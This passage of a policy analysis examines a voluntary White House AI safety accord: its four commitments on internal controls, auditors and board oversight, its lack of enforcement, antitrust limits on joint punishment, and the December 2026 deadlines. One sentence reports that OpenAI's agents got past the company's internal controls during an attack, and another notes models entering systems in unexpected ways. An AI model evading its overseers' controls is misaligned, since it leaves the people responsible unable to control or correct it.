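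The accord did bring in xAI, which the Forum had not. A company whose rivals had called it reckless now had the same written commitments as they did. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four of them:

- controls inside the company that track a model's dangerous abilities, check its behavior and can block it from launching cyberattacks;
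- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an outside auditor to verify that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and follow up on problems.

Several of the signatories already did some of this. OpenAI had internal controls before the Hugging Face attack, and its agents got past them.

The accord is voluntary, and the accounts of it mention no fine, suspension or expulsion for a company that breaks it. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Breaking a promise would embarrass a company, and the president could add to the embarrassment. If a company misled its customers about an audit, the FTC might be able to sue it for deception, but the agency could have done that without the accord.

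The other five signatories also couldn't safely punish the offender together. Encouragement from officials doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law, so an agreement to cut off the offender's chips or cloud computing could still be an illegal boycott. Nvidia, the only signatory that supplies most of the others, could refuse a customer by itself, but there is no sign that it has promised to.

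Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. For two months the commitments had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
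| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for independent board members to have met and checked the company's compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. The planned controls are also relevant to the summer's incidents because they are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

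But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan reports that the audit itself has no deadline. The companies write their own internal standards and have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. A careless company could keep all five commitments on time and still have weak controls.

Ferguson, who distrusted the companies' request for an exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. He is well placed to object if the signatories use their regular talks about standards to keep competitors out. But the accord doesn't give him the power to make a signatory fix controls that its auditor finds inadequate.
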